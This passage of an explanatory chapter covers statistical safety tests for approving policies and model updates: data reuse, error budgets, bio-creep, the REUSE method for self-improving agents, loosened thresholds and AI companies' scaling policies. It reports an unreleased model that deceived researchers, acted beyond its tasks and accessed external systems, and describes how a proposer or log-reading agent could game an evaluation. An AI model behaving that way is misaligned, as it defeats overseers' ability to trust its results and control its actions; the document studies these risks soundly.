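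### Daedalus and Daedalus2

In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues proposed two algorithms that make repeated attempts automatically. Daedalus starts with a list that contains only the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance, and record a batch of new trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of the batch to the search set and the rest to the test set.
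3. Find a candidate with the search set and test it on the test set.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and discard all the test data. Otherwise keep the test data.

Thomas and colleagues prove their guarantee for Daedalus but recommend Daedalus2, which never discards test data. Its test set therefore keeps growing, which can make it possible to approve better policies. They acknowledge that old test data can influence later candidates, but they consider the effect small and expect the test's excessive conservatism to far outweigh it when the exact bound is used.

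Test data influence later candidates indirectly, by helping to decide which policy the algorithm accepts. That policy collects the next batch of data, part of which goes into the search set and shapes the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the original test data. Until the first acceptance, the initial policy collects all the data, so the test data have no such influence and Daedalus2 with an exact bound keeps its guarantee in each round.

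The pseudocode for Daedalus empties the test set only after an acceptance, so the set also grows during a run of refusals, although the paper describes it as always one batch in size. Daedalus2 therefore has more test data than Daedalus only after the first acceptance, which is also when Daedalus2's guarantee weakens.

The low error rates described earlier for Mountain Car are from Daedalus2. They are reassuring for that problem, but they do not isolate the effect of reusing the data because they include decisions about safe candidates. The candidates also came from an automatic search that was not designed to exploit the test set. A developer who studies the test results might exploit it unintentionally.

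The 2015 paper also wrongly states that the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, or 10% at δ = 0.05. In the first example in this section, 14 independent tests of unsafe candidates have a 51% chance of at least one error. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound to kδ, up to a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 70% after 14 rounds and 100% from the 20th round on, at which point it guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the bound may be too pessimistic. Nobody had shown whether the smaller value 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds for Daedalus, where the rounds share search data and are not independent.

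### Whether a refusal leaks information

Daedalus keeps its test data after a refusal, which looks like the mistake it avoids after an acceptance. The developer learns something about the data when a candidate does not pass, and then tests the next candidate on the same data.

Nakkiran and Błasiok describe a thought experiment that resolves this. Before touching the test data, the developer could imagine that every candidate fails and write down what to try next each time. This list does not depend on the test data, so the union bound applies to it. The real developer follows the same list, moving on after each refusal, until a candidate passes. The test data therefore affect only how far down the list the developer goes.

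This also covers a developer who changes approach after a refusal, since the change could have been on the list. The developer does not have to write the list, which would be impractical when each candidate takes weeks of work. The total error probability can still be as high as kδ, but reusing the data does not raise it above that.

The argument fails if the developer sees more than the refusal. Suppose a program reports that a candidate's upper bound exceeded the limit by 0.002, or that most of the harm occurred in patients over 70. Many different reports are possible, each could lead to a different next candidate, and the developer can adjust the policy to fit the particular records used in the safety test. A bare "No Solution Found" is less useful than a detailed diagnosis but much safer, and developers can get a diagnosis from the search set instead.

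Unlike a refusal, an acceptance leads to several possible histories if the process continues afterwards. These histories differ in which candidate passed and when, and each can lead to different later candidates.

### Dividing the error budget

A developer who plans k attempts can run each test at δ/k, which limits the probability of one or more false acceptances to δ. With an exact bound, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the earlier example with Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate whose sample mean was 0.05 below the limit needed 600 test records at δ = 0.05. Dividing that δ among 14 attempts raises the requirement to 1,127 records per test, and dividing it among 1,000 raises it to 1,981.

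If the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can allot δ/[t(t + 1)] of the error rate to attempt t. With δ = 0.05, the shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts there are. The 14th attempt then needs 1,669 records. This limit holds only if the developer counts every attempt, including those nobody wrote up.

The t-test is less suited to small shares of the error rate. A test at an error level of 0.00005 relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where the approximation can be badly wrong even if it is accurate at 0.05.

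*The Generic Holdout* extends the method to a process that continues after acceptances. The developer may use the search data freely, but learns only whether each candidate passed on the holdout set, and stops after a acceptances or k attempts in total. If each test has an error level of δ′, the probability of any false acceptance is at most

kᵃ × δ′.

The factor kᵃ is an upper limit on the number of different candidates that could be tested across all possible sequences of results. When a = 1, the factor is k, as in the union bound for a fixed list.

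If the developer wants to make up to 100 attempts and stop after three acceptances, each test needs an error level of 0.05/1,000,000. In the Hoeffding example, one holdout set of about 3,360 records is enough for the whole process, while fresh test sets for all 100 attempts would take about 152,000 records. However, each test is far stricter, so a candidate with a small margin is less likely to pass.

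Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could keep the holdout data and answer only "true" or "false". An outside body could do the same for a safety test.

### Approving changes to medical software

Revealing only pass or fail helps little if the developer leaves out the correction for repeated testing. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who made 50 successive changes to a diagnostic model and tested them all on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was unacceptable. The developer altered the weights of irrelevant variables and, whenever a change passed, kept moving that weight in the same direction.

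When each test was run at an error level of 10% without a correction, the process approved at least one inferior change in 75% of 400 simulations. On average, the test results indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02 when it had actually fallen by 0.025. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.) Fifty independent tests at that level would have produced at least one error 99.5% of the time, so the similarity between successive models made an error less likely. All the methods with a correction held the error rate to the intended 10%.

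With only two possible results per test, T changes could lead to 2^T − 1 different tests. For 15 changes that is 32,767, and an equal division gives each test an error level of about 0.000003. Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in three ways:

- **Recycling.** When the test approves a change, its share of the error budget passes to later tests. If the approved change was acceptable, that share could not have caused an error. If it was not, an error has already happened, and the guarantee only concerns whether there is at least one.
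- **Similarity.** Tests of similar models tend to err together, so the method calculates the combined error probability instead of adding up the individual ones.
- **A plan.** The developer describes in advance how the model would change if nobody looked at the test results. The closer the real changes stay to this plan, the smaller the correction.

An example with two changes shows how recycling works. There are three possible tests: one of the first change, one of the second if the first passes, and one of the second if the first fails. With a total budget of 10%, each test initially gets 3.3%. If the first change passes, the test of the second gets 6.7% instead.

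In another simulation, the developer retrained the model as new data arrived, so most changes improved it. With 800 test cases and 15 attempts, the equal division approved 2 changes on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, recycling with similarity approved 5, and the version with a plan approved 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with a plan and 0.75 with the equal division. When the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure from intensive care records, the methods ranked in the same order but differed less.

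### Decline without any statistical error

A series of approvals can make a system worse even if every test result is correct. This happens when each test allows a small loss relative to the last approved version. For example, a new drug may be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, the losses accumulate, which researchers call bio-creep.

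Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a protocol agreed in advance. They measured a program by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

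In one simulation, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A program that started with 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity would have 74.5% and 76.5% after 20 updates.

The program consistently declined in this way under a protocol that compared each update only with the latest version. Comparing updates only with the original version prevents the program from falling below its starting point by more than the permitted margin, but the program can still lose all its later gains. This second protocol did about as badly as approving every update when the proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better.

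Feng and colleagues instead approve an update only if it is acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. The test starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure. Because the update must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the full error level. However, each additional comparison gives a good update another chance to fail.

The protocol controls errors over time by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Testing an update uses part of the error budget, which is restored when that test drops out of the window. If the window never ends, the budget never recovers, and eventually almost no update can pass. With a finite window, the guarantee does not cover the whole life of the product. The simulations allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps, or roughly two in 150 steps.

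A second protocol adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Ordinary approvals do not add to it, because a manufacturer could collect them by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. Both protocols controlled bio-creep in the simulations. The protocol that used only the latest version had better average performance when updates alternated between improving and declining, because its individual tests were less strict.

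These guarantees assume that patients and data sources stay the same. A year later, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods need identically distributed data over the whole period, and looks for protocols that still control errors when patients or data sources change.

The insulin constraint requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline at avoiding low blood sugar, with no margin, so bio-creep can occur only after at least one false acceptance. If a clinic adds a tolerance and makes each accepted policy the new baseline, bio-creep can occur without a false acceptance. In the published experiments, Daedalus keeps its performance floor at an estimate of the initial policy's performance. This prevents a long decline, but a policy can still pass the safety test while being worse than the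 last one accepted.

### REUSE: counting the possible histories

AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts may test hundreds of modifications on one benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REUSE for this situation. In each round, a program proposes up to K modified versions of the current system. REUSE tests them on a fixed set of n tasks and tells the program only which version, if any, it promotes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every version promoted during the run has higher true average performance than the system it replaces.

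The test uses only the tasks on which the candidate and the current system have different outcomes. Let M be the number of these disagreements, and n₊ the number the candidate wins, meaning that only the candidate solves the task. If the candidate were no better, it would win each disagreement with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. This test is exact for any sample size. For 30 wins in 40 disagreements the p-value is 0.0011, and for 31 wins it is 0.0003.

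REUSE then has to account for all the candidates that different test results could have led to. Suppose there have been a promotions before round t. They could have happened in C(t − 1, a) different sets of rounds, where C(t − 1, a) is the number of ways to choose a rounds out of t − 1. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, a) × Kᵃ possible histories. The budget for testing one candidate is

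δ / [t(t + 1) × (a + 1)(a + 2) × C(t − 1, a) × Kᵃ⁺¹].

The first two factors in the denominator divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions. The remaining factors divide it equally among the histories and the K candidates in the current round. The budgets for all possible combinations of round, number of promotions, history and candidate add up to at most δ.

REUSE uses half of each budget for the coin-toss test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With δ = 0.05, the test becomes stricter as follows:

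| Situation | Possible histories | Budget per candidate | Wins needed in 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 8 candidates | 1 | 0.0016 | 31 |
| Round 10 after 2 promotions, 8 candidates per round | 2,304 | 0.000000002 | 38 |
| Round 4 after 2 promotions, 1 candidate per round | 3 | 0.00007 | 33 |

Without promotions, the number of possible histories is always 1, which agrees with the earlier argument that refusals alone do not leak information. Each further refusal still uses up some of the budget, but promotions reduce it much faster.

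Sun and colleagues show that, for a broad class of tests, the standard must become much stricter as promotions accumulate. In their proof, a proposer attaches meaningless random features to very small real improvements. When a candidate is promoted, the proposer learns that the test set happens to favour the attached feature. After many promotions, the proposer combines the favoured features in a candidate with no real improvement. If the standard has risen too slowly, this candidate almost certainly passes, even though the proposer has seen only promotion decisions.

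The stricter standard makes small improvements undetectable. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/budget) / n),

where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 2,000 tasks, this is 2.3 percentage points for the last row of the table and 3.2 for the middle row. With 10,000 tasks the figures fall to 1.0 and 1.4 points.

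### What the REUSE experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. They ran every method 30 times with different random seeds and measured the real effect of each promotion on 50,000 separate examples. A false promotion was one that did not improve accuracy on those examples. Gains are in percentage points:

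| Rule for promotion | False / all, 2,000 test items | Final gain | False / all, 10,000 test items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Each candidate tested at 5% | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Budget split evenly over 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions and finished with about the same gain as the rule that took the best score. The even split also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 test items it missed most of the possible improvement. With 10,000, its gain was almost as large as the others', so the choice of method matters most when test data are scarce.

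REUSE's advantage over the even split probably comes from testing fewer, larger changes rather than from its budget formula. In these experiments, REUSE's proposer worked on a draft and submitted it to the test set only after it had shown a clear improvement on 20,000 development examples. This happened only about four times per run in a follow-up with ten new seeds. The other methods used the test set in every round. Testing fewer changes uses less of the error budget, and larger improvements are easier to confirm.

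A variant of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round supports this explanation. With 2,000 test items, it made 30 promotions in 30 runs, compared with 38 for the even split. With 10,000, it made 100, compared with 194. By round 20, the variant's test is stricter than the even split's, even without any promotions. A developer could get much of the benefit with a simpler rule that allows at most five submissions, each with one candidate. Only 31 tests are then possible, and dividing the allowed error equally among them gives each an error level of 0.0016.

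The final test can still catch bad candidates that pass the screening. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening by using only 500 development examples and a lower threshold. REUSE then rejected all 9 submitted candidates that were not real improvements and promoted 47 that were. Without the final test, the same procedure made 6 false promotions in 10 runs, although the final gains were similar.

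Thirty runs without a failure are too few to confirm the 5% guarantee, as with the 30 trials of HC-RLHF. The guarantee depends on the proof, which requires that nobody uses the test items in development and that the proposer learns nothing from them except the promotion decisions. An agent that can read the evaluation logs would break the second condition.

REUSE can also certify how much the system has improved in total. With 2,000 test items, adding up the lower bounds for each promotion gave an average of 0.92 points, far below the real gain of 7.02. Comparing the final system with the original one gave a lower bound of 3.10 points, because this comparison needs only one margin of error instead of one for each promotion.

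False promotions did little damage in this experiment. The rule that took the best score made 75 of them and still reached the same final accuracy, because the worst one lost only 0.89 points and later promotions made up for the losses. That reasoning does not apply to safety, because later improvements may not undo the harm from one unsafe policy.

REUSE certifies performance but not safety, so it would promote a modification that solves more tasks but also causes a rare, serious error more often. Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost to future work. A developer could add a safety test with its own error budget, but testing for rare harms would require many cases. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean cases certified a rate below 1 in 1,000. With the error budget in the last row of the first REUSE table, 0.00007, certifying the same rate would take about 9,600.

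## Pressure to loosen the threshold

Repeated attempts make a false acceptance more likely even when the requirement stays the same. After a series of refusals, people may also loosen the requirement.

Suppose long experience shows that a clinic's current treatment harms 5% of patients. A new policy must harm no more than that, with δ = 0.05. In the safety test, the candidate harms 39 of 1,000 patients. A policy that harms exactly 5% would do this well or better about 6% of the time, which is more than δ allows, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The clinic could reverse this result in five ways without testing another patient:

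| Change | Effect on the same results |
|---|---|
| Raise the error level δ to 0.10 | Passes, because 6% is below 10% |
| Raise the permitted harm to 5.1% | Passes, because a policy at that limit would do this well only 4.5% of the time |
| Reclassify one injury as unrelated to treatment | Passes, because 38 or fewer injuries would occur only 4.3% of the time |
| Replace the exact test with a t-test | Passes, with an upper bound of 4.9% |
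| Compare the candidate with an older treatment that harmed 7% | Passes easily |

### What remains of the guarantee

If the clinic always raises δ to 0.10 when a candidate fails at 0.05, its error level is 0.10 from the start. If it keeps raising δ until the candidate passes, it has no guarantee. Running the second test on new patients increases the error level further, because an unsafe policy then has up to a 14.5% chance (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) of passing at least one of the two tests.

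Raising the permitted harm weakens the statistics less, because the confidence bound does not depend on the limit. The clinic can be 95% confident that the candidate harms fewer than about 5.1% of patients, whatever limit it sets. It can therefore validly guarantee a limit of 6%, even if it chose that limit after seeing the data. But raising the limit to 6% removes the original guarantee, because a policy that harms slightly more than 5% of patients then passes about 37% of the time, up from 4%.

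Changing the definition of harm is easier to hide. Somebody who knows the result can usually find one injury among the 39 that has another possible cause, and exclude it. The guarantee then covers only the injuries that still count, and only if the clinic settled the definition before it saw the results. The clinic would also have to recount the injuries under the current treatment using the new definition. If that lowered the current treatment's rate from 5% to 4.9%, the candidate would fail again.

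Changing the test may raise the error rate slightly or greatly. Here the t-test passes any candidate with 39 injuries or fewer, so its true error rate is 6% instead of 5%. For the rare harm in an earlier example, the t-test's error rate was at least 63%. If the clinic tries several tests and reports whichever one passes the candidate, their error levels can add up, as they do over repeated attempts.

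With a new baseline, the guarantee holds only relative to that baseline. Here the clinic would learn that the candidate is safer than a treatment it no longer uses. A pilot project can loosen the threshold in a similar but less visible way. If the clinic runs an uncertified policy "on trial" for a year, that policy becomes the baseline, and the next candidate only has to match it.

### When loosening is justified

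A refusal doesn't itself justify loosening a requirement, but it can lead people to notice a reason that does. The clinic may discover that its current treatment harms more patients than it believed, which makes delay more harmful. It may find that no treatment could meet the limit. Or it may have chosen a needlessly conservative bound. For these 1,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.8%, while the exact test, which uses the fact that each patient is either harmed or not, gives one just under 5.1%. Both guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, so a clinic can switch to the exact test without losing any safety if it does so before seeing any results.

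The clinic can ask whether it would have made the same change if the candidate had passed. It would probably still have acted on new evidence about the current treatment, but probably would not have reopened one injured patient's file.

### Repeated refusals as evidence

A developer who has had five refusals may conclude that the test is too strict, but the candidates may also be unsafe. How strongly the refusals suggest this depends on the test's power.

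Suppose all the candidates come from one training method, and either all of them are safe or none is. The developer starts with even odds. An unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and each test uses fresh data. After k refusals,

Pr(safe) = (1 − power)ᵏ / [(1 − power)ᵏ + 0.95ᵏ].

| Refusals | Power 10% | Power 30% | Power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 42% | 10% |
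| 5 | 43% | 18% | about 0.001% |
| 10 | 37% | 4.5% | practically zero |

If the test has 30% power, five refusals reduce the probability that the candidates are safe to 18%. With 10% power, five refusals reduce it only to 43%, and it would take 28 to reach 18%. A test with 10% power refuses safe candidates 90% of the time and unsafe ones 95% of the time, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the candidates are unsafe. With 90% power, one refusal is stronger evidence than five at 30% power.

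The developer who complains about the test could therefore be right. But collecting more data is a better first remedy for a weak test than raising δ. If the estimates are roughly normal, raising the power from 30% to 80% at the same δ takes about five times as many records. Starting from 10%, it takes about 47 times as many. Collecting that many may be impossible, and this is when developers are most tempted to loosen the threshold.

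Loosening the threshold also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. With 30% power, a candidate that passes on the first attempt has an 86% probability of being safe. If it passes after five refusals, the probability is 57%. If the developer raises δ to 0.20 after those five refusals, power rises to about 61%, but a candidate that then passes has only a 40% probability of being safe.

The probability in this example depends on assumptions about how the candidates are related. If the developer tests five similar candidates on the same records, the refusals are largely redundant, and the probability may stay close to the 42% that follows a single refusal. If each candidate comes from a different method, five failures are little evidence about the sixth. A count of refusals is hard to interpret without an estimate of power, which developers can get in advance by simulating candidates with a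 plausible safety margin.

### The Challenger launch and ignored warnings

*The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), is the best-known account of an organisation whose standard slipped. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it.

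Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any. They investigated, concluded that the ring would still seal with a good margin, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they accepted that too. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. Vaughan argues that these managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, rather than knowingly breaking rules or gambling with lives, and that years of small decisions had changed what counted as normal under those procedures.

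The engineers' case was weaker than it could have been because the debate focused on flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose this comparison after the accident, so the figure somewhat overstates the evidence.

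Vaughan's account shows how a standard can fall without anybody deciding to lower it, but not how often this happens, since it covers one organisation that became famous for a disaster. NASA had no equivalent of δ, the algorithm's threshold, which stays fixed until somebody edits it. This makes drift in the threshold easier to detect. The definition of harm can drift more easily because people interpret it case by case, as NASA's engineers interpreted damage.

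In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

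However, clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results fit better with clinicians discounting warnings that contain no new information than with people getting used to any warning and no longer responding. The study was observational, and ignoring a repeated reminder may often have been correct.

This evidence applies only partly to refusals. A clinician dismisses a reminder in seconds, many times a day, while a developer may receive one refusal after weeks of work and has far more to gain by overturning it. But both studies give a reason to avoid tests that almost always lead to a refusal. If people learn that refusals are usually uninformative, they will disregard the informative ones too.

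### Competitors as a baseline

AI companies face similar pressure when their own rules would require them to withhold a model. Their frameworks link levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs, but they do not set a δ or give a statistical guarantee. Withholding a model resembles an algorithm's refusal to return a policy, and earlier models remain in use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of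 the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

The clause replaces a fixed limit with a comparison to the least careful competitor. The argument for it is that OpenAI's own safeguards may prevent little harm if that competitor creates most of the risk. But both companies could become less safe even if OpenAI stays more careful than the competitor, as the clause requires. OpenAI also makes this comparison in ordinary decisions, since its advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. This is not evidence that OpenAI has used the clause to lower a requirement.

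### Anthropic's decision on pausing

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and changed its commitments in advance. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards before a model reached the next capability level. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to doing alone.

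In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining these safeguards to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

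The first reason describes a test with little power. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in these cases, but the ambiguous results did little to persuade others to act. The third reason is competition. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was always conditional. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Under the third version, it starts from weaker safeguards and will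 strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The revision weakened some future safeguards, though it lowered none already in place. The policy now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model. It also no longer has a separate threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had promised that, at that threshold, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The next threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

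Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Yet they came to view the revision more favourably than they did at first. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also value Anthropic's new reports on the overall risk from its models, though these rely largely on the company's self-assessment.

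According to their analysis, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a pause. The argument applies to any strict threshold, since people who cannot change a rule may distort the measurements instead. This is a good reason to have someone else take the measurements, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence, since a company that faces no consequence can report a danger accurately and still proceed.

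Anthropic made the change before a model had triggered the most demanding requirements, which is better than making it after an unwelcome result. It had left less time with an earlier change, when it narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards in May 2025, the same month it first applied them. The old standard left only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state out of the threats it covered, while the new one left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by employees. That may be correct, but the explanation would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it a year before it first applied the safeguards.

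### A model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier in September, served as the baseline.

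Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. The release does not show that the company lowered its threshold, because the new model may have behaved better than the earlier one. An effective test would often lead a company to hold back one model and release a later one. To tell whether the threshold changed, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark that applied each time.

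Other evidence from those months points towards stricter rules. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such run at the frontier. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

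OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt to development at the "Critical" level of capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, for cybersecurity. Because the 2025 framework hadn't specified the necessary safeguards, it provides no earlier standard for judging the ones OpenAI then applied.

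### Safeguards for changing a threshold

The simplest protection is to fix the whole requirement before testing: the limit, the definition of harm, the test, the baseline and δ. A developer who expects to need a second attempt can plan for it by splitting the error budget between the attempts. The plan can also state which events would justify a change, as OpenAI's competitor clause does. It only helps if it is specific, because wording such as "adequate safeguards, to be decided" leaves the decision until the pressure is greatest. The plan can also be wrong, so it needs a procedure for revision.

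People other than the developers should run that procedure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The board and the trust must also approve any risk report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on releases and on changes to the framework, but the company's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. On paper, Anthropic's arrangement better separates those who want a change from those who approve it, although a company's board shares its commercial interests.

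Complete outsiders are not necessarily better judges. If they are blamed for every unsafe policy but not for the harm that delay causes, they have no reason to approve even a justified change to the threshold. They should have to answer for both unsafe policies and harmful delays.

New test data matter most after a change to the definition of harm or the statistical test. People usually study the results in detail before deciding on such a change, so they learn much more than that the candidate failed. The clinic can see in advance that any of the five changes will make the candidate pass on the old data, but the candidate could fail again with new patients.

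With more data, the clinic may also be able to keep its 5% limit. If the candidate's true rate of harm is 3.9%, it has about a 48% chance of passing the original test with another 1,000 patients and about a 96% chance with another 4,000. A policy that violates the limit still passes at most 5% of the time. The clinic has to pay for the additional data and set aside part of its error budget for the second test.

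A public record of refusals lets outsiders check the rest. It should list every attempt, the requirement in force, the test's estimated power, and any later changes with the reasons for them. Without it, outsiders can't tell an acceptance on the first attempt from one on the sixth, although in the earlier example the probability of safety was 86% for the first and 57% for the sixth. Anthropic publishes a record of revisions to its policy, so readers could trace the narrowed security standard of May 2025. It lists three further versions between April and May 2026. However, this record covers changes to the rules, not models that failed.

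A record can also encourage developers to avoid refusals by running unofficial tests first and submitting only candidates that are sure to pass. These tests do no harm if they use separate data, as the screening in the REUSE experiments did, but tests on the official data make the certification unreliable without appearing in the record. An outside body that holds the data could prevent this by logging each request, and it could release detailed results once it has retired the data.

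## What clinical practice shows about abstaining

Doctors often have to decide what to do before they know what is wrong with a patient, and medicine has a formal theory of when to hold back. Clinics have also used AI systems that decline some cases, which provides evidence about what happens to those patients and the staff who handle their cases.

### Treating, testing or waiting

A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, order a test first, or do neither for now. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not, the threshold is

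H / (H + B).

Suppose a treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients who have the disease and kills 2 of every 100 people who receive it unnecessarily. The threshold for treating is then a 2/22, or about 9%, probability of disease. If no test is available, the doctor should treat a patient whose probability is 15%, even though that patient probably does not have the disease.

In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended the model to cases where a test is available. It then has two thresholds, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* defines in plain terms. Below the test threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify any action. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor is confident enough to treat without testing. If the test detects a share s of sick patients, wrongly flags a share f of healthy ones, and does harm T to everybody who takes it, the thresholds are

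test threshold = (f H + T) / (f H + s B),

treatment threshold = ((1 − f) H − T) / ((1 − f) H + (1 − s) B).

Let the test detect 80% of cases, wrongly flag 5% of healthy people and kill 1 patient in 1,000. The thresholds are then 1.2% and 31%, and the doctor should test everybody in between. For 1,000 patients who each have a 25% probability of disease, the options compare as follows:

| Choice | Lives saved by treatment | Deaths from treatment or testing | Net lives saved |
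|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Test first, with an immediate result | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Test first, with a slow result | 32 | 2 | 30 |

If the doctor treats nobody, the third column shows no deaths, but 35 more patients die overall than if the doctor treats everybody. In the last row, waiting for the result reduces the benefit of treatment by a fifth. That makes immediate treatment the better choice, and the treatment threshold falls from 31% to 20%.

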